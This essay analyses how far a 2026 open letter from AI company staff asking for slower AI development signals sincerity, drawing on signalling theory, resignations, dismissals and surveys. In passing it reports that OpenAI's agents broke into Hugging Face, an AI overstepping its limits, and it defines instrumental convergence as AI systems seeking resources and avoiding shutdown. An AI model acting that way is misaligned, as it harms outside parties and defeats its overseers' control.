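Signatures can be compared in the same way, by how much more likely a sincere person is to sign than an insincere one. If 90% of sincerely worried staff and 60% of insincere staff would sign, a signature multiplies the odds of sincerity by 90/60, or 1.5. If the consequences of signing deter all but 10% of the insincere, a signature multiplies the odds by 9. The table shows the result for an observer who initially thinks half of the staff are sincere and for one who thinks a fifth are.

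| | Odds multiplied by | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% | Chance of sincerity, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap signature | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Costly signature | 9 | 90% | 69% |

A signature that is easy to give is therefore weak evidence that any one signer meant it. But the letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and even the suspicious observer should conclude that about 310 of the signers meant it.

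Talk can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing by speaking, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). How much a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's aims differ from their own. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the employees know where. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the employees always want them 0.1 stricter. The employees would exaggerate if asked for an exact figure, but the government can believe them if they say only whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3).

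To see why, suppose the danger is 0.3, so the employees want a strictness of 0.4. If they say "low", the government picks the middle of the low range, 0.15, and if they say "high", it picks the middle of the high range, 0.65. Both are 0.25 away from what they want, so they have no reason to prefer either answer. They do better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If the two sides' aims are 0.25 or more apart, though, the government should ignore whatever the employees say.

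This bears on two of the complaints. A vague message may be the most that honest but biased insiders can convey credibly, so vagueness is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The direction of the bias also matters, because a warning counts for more when it comes from people who would rather not give it. If the employees wanted rules 0.1 *looser* than the government did, perhaps to protect the value of their shares, the line would move to 0.7, and a warning of high danger would justify a strictness of 0.85 instead of 0.65. In the model the government knows which way the employees lean, but in the real dispute people disagree about that.

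### What signing cost in July

Most signatories took little risk by signing, and may even have pleased their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and their employees supplied 863 of the 1,134 signatures (76%) on the list that akrolsmir copied on launch day. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive also signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, as The Decoder reported, so it was not purely a company project.

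That pressure cannot have been very strong, because about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the evening of the launch. Given how few signed, the 90% and 60% in the example are far too high as estimates of how many people would sign, but only the ratio between them matters for judging a signature. If 12% of the sincere and 2% of the insincere signed, a signature would multiply the odds of sincerity by 6. Silence would be only weak evidence of insincerity, since 88% of the sincere would have stayed silent too.

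Signing was probably riskier for the 253 signatories from Google and Meta, neither of which endorsed the letter. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed it, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies for their talk of doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A Meta employee who signed was publicly disagreeing with the person who controls the company. The signatures from Google and Meta should count for more than those from Anthropic or OpenAI, though there are far fewer of them.

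Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Anonymity made signing even less risky, because it protected them from their employers' displeasure. But it also removed most of the reward, since nobody can win public admiration for a signature without a name, so virtue signalling is a poor explanation for why they signed.

The signatories include people whose own work a slowdown would restrict, such as Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and Jason Teplitz, who leads work on pretraining systems at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Safe Superintelligence, had also signed by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). These signatories know a great deal about how fast AI is moving. The list also contains recruiters and salespeople, who may be just as sincere but can tell outsiders less about the technology.

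The most senior people have the most money at stake, but it isn't obvious whether they would gain or lose from regulation. Someone who owns 1% of a company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion if a slowdown cuts its value by a tenth, and gains $1 billion if rules that hold back competitors raise its value by as much. The letter doesn't specify a rule, so outsiders can't tell which outcome a signatory expects. Ordinary employees with shares are in the same position on a smaller scale. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their staff have less to gain or lose.

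### What the signatories wrote

Seventy signatories added public comments, which are more informative than the signatures. Some criticise the writer's own employer or industry. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Jon Wolverton, also of Google, thought that competition led all the AI companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described the industry's project as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". A company preparing to sell shares seems unlikely to benefit from that statement.

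Other comments play down the danger or express reservations, whereas a marketing campaign would probably have had a more consistent message. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. An anonymous Meta employee wrote that people had exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of frontier models, but signed because even moderately able models could attack hospitals and schools. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture.

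Only 6% of the signatories commented, so those who did are unlikely to be typical. But their disagreements suggest that they were expressing their own views.

### Those who gave something up

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months and collected the shares first, so the resignation is much closer to Spence's kind of signal than a signature is.

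The signal is limited because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his former employer, and a post with more than 115 million views brings its own rewards. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that he witnessed wrongdoing.

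Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He still works there, so he has given up less than Coxon, but he contradicted the reassuring message a company normally wants before a share sale. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed, which suggests that speaking this openly is fairly safe at Anthropic. When an employer tolerates criticism, staff can speak more easily, so each statement is weaker evidence of conviction.

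Politicians responded quickly. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new AI rules after Coxon went public.

### The letters of 2023 and 2024

The July letter had two well-known predecessors, which differed greatly in what they cost the people who signed.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. A few worked at DeepMind, but most had no frontier model to pause, so they were asking others to make the sacrifice. Elon Musk's signature is the best example of the signalling that sceptics complain about, because he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month.

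No leading company announced a pause in response to the letter, but governments became more active that year. The White House obtained its voluntary commitments in July, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November. The letter may have helped by making the subject respectable, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have drawn governments' attention anyway.

The June 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" had only 13 signatories. According to The Hill, they were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six stayed anonymous. None of the current OpenAI employees gave their names. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies responsible. According to a summary by AI for Less Suffering, they asked the companies to stop using agreements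 that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels fail.

One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company earlier that year, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he did not know that it would when he refused. By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Their departures are more ambiguous evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal, because some of them moved to well-paid jobs at rivals.

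The 2024 letter was much smaller than the 2023 one but had clearer results, although it was one cause among several. Its requests were specific enough for a legislator to copy. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but it has not become law. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements shortly before the letter, after press reports about them, and later published its policy on raising concerns.

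The employees' letter of 2026 falls between the two earlier letters. Its signatories work at frontier AI companies, as in 2024, but most had their employers' approval, and their request is less specific than that of either earlier letter. Three of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter by name, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, signed again in 2026, so at least these three had been willing to speak when it was harder.

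### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff who had signed the July letter. By their own account, Wang had coined the term "pacing".

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

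The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors, believes that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

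In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They also mention an allegation about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the security breach was serious or a pretext, because OpenAI has published no evidence for its account and the researchers have an obvious interest in theirs. A company investigating a breach does need to control sensitive information, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees.

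The three dismissals are poor evidence that signing the July letter was dangerous. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and the three people dismissed make up less than 1% of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed it. The reasons both sides have given for the dismissals concern dealings with outside evaluators and rival companies, and access to private messages, not the signatures.

The employees' statements are better evidence that safety staff now face a risk when they work closely with outsiders, or at least believe they do. If the rules are unclear, an employee may keep quiet whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The company has faced this complaint before. In August 2024, Fortune reported that Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI.

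The more OpenAI's employees stand to lose by speaking, the fewer statements they make and the more believable those statements become. If fear cut the share of worried staff who spoke from 90% to 20%, and the share of insincere staff who did from 60% to 2%, each statement would multiply the odds that the speaker was sincere by 10 instead of 1.5. But 80% of the worried staff would say nothing, and the public would lose warnings it might need.

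### What a motive can and cannot show

Employees' sincerity doesn't determine whether their statements are true. Even if every signatory had wanted only to raise a share price, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. As with the companies' commercial motives, the important question is whether outsiders can check the claim.

Insiders can see things that outsiders cannot, and some of their claims can later be checked. In a comment on the July letter, Joseph wrote that Anthropic's models were doing more of the work of building AI every month and had significantly sped up the company's progress. METR's October estimate of the company's speed supported this claim, which might have seemed like hype in July.

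Insiders also have blind spots. Because Anthropic recruits people who already fear AI, some of its employees' signatures reflect opinions they held before they joined, not what they saw inside. Coxon, who shares the fear of extinction, said the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China.

Proponents also argue that AI employees who ask for restraint are acting against their own interest, because limits on frontier research would make their work slower and perhaps less valuable. This is convincing for a researcher whose career depends on building larger models, but less so for the leaders of a company that might gain from rules on its competitors.

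### Asking to be stopped while carrying on

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, stated the most common response to the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." The argument relies on revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want better than their words do. By this reasoning, people who say AI is moving too fast but keep working to speed it up apparently want it to move fast.

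The usual answer is that employees have not had the choice that would reveal their preference. In the two-company game, a company that races shows that it would rather race than slow down alone, but not whether it would prefer both companies to slow down, because it cannot bring that about by itself. Geoff Penington of OpenAI described a similar conflict. Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

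The answer is even stronger for an ordinary employee, because one researcher who leaves a company of more than 5,000 people barely changes its speed, and the company can hire a replacement. If a safety researcher leaves, that may make matters worse. An employee who stays may therefore still want everyone to slow down, though they may also be staying for the salary.

But a company could use this answer to excuse almost any inaction. The answer explains why a company does not stop alone, but not why it fails to take steps that would put it at little disadvantage, or to support a rule that would bind everyone. The chief scientists who signed in July could have published a draft rule that day without losing any ground to a rival, so The AI Daily Brief's criticism was fair in that respect when it appeared. It is less fair to Amodei now, since he has proposed specific limits and Anthropic has adopted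 a short waiting period on its own.

The companies' record of supporting binding rules is mixed. Amodei's November outline would restrict Anthropic, but the bill the company privately showed to Congress was much weaker. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's sincerity as an organisation, but it is little evidence about the several hundred employees who signed in July, most of whom presumably had no part in drafting the bill. Sinofsky's charge is therefore more damaging to executives, who can change what their companies build and lobby for, than to their staff.

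### Researchers with nothing to sell

Surveys suggest that worry about AI is common among researchers who do not work for AI companies, which would be surprising if the worry were mainly a sales technique.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey took place before most of the events in this dispute.

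More recent surveys are smaller or ask about different things. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety that systems with very different goals tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read about them.

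Concern does not translate into support for stopping. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70% opposed halting research towards artificial general intelligence until full safety and control mechanisms existed, but 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts published the same year, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

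These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the danger to impress investors. They also fit the cautious wording of the July letter better than they fit a general pause. But all the surveys predate the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of 2026, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer them. None of the surveys sampled the staff of the frontier companies as a group, so nobody knows how the nine in ten Anthropic employees who had not signed by the evening of 28 July would have answered in private.
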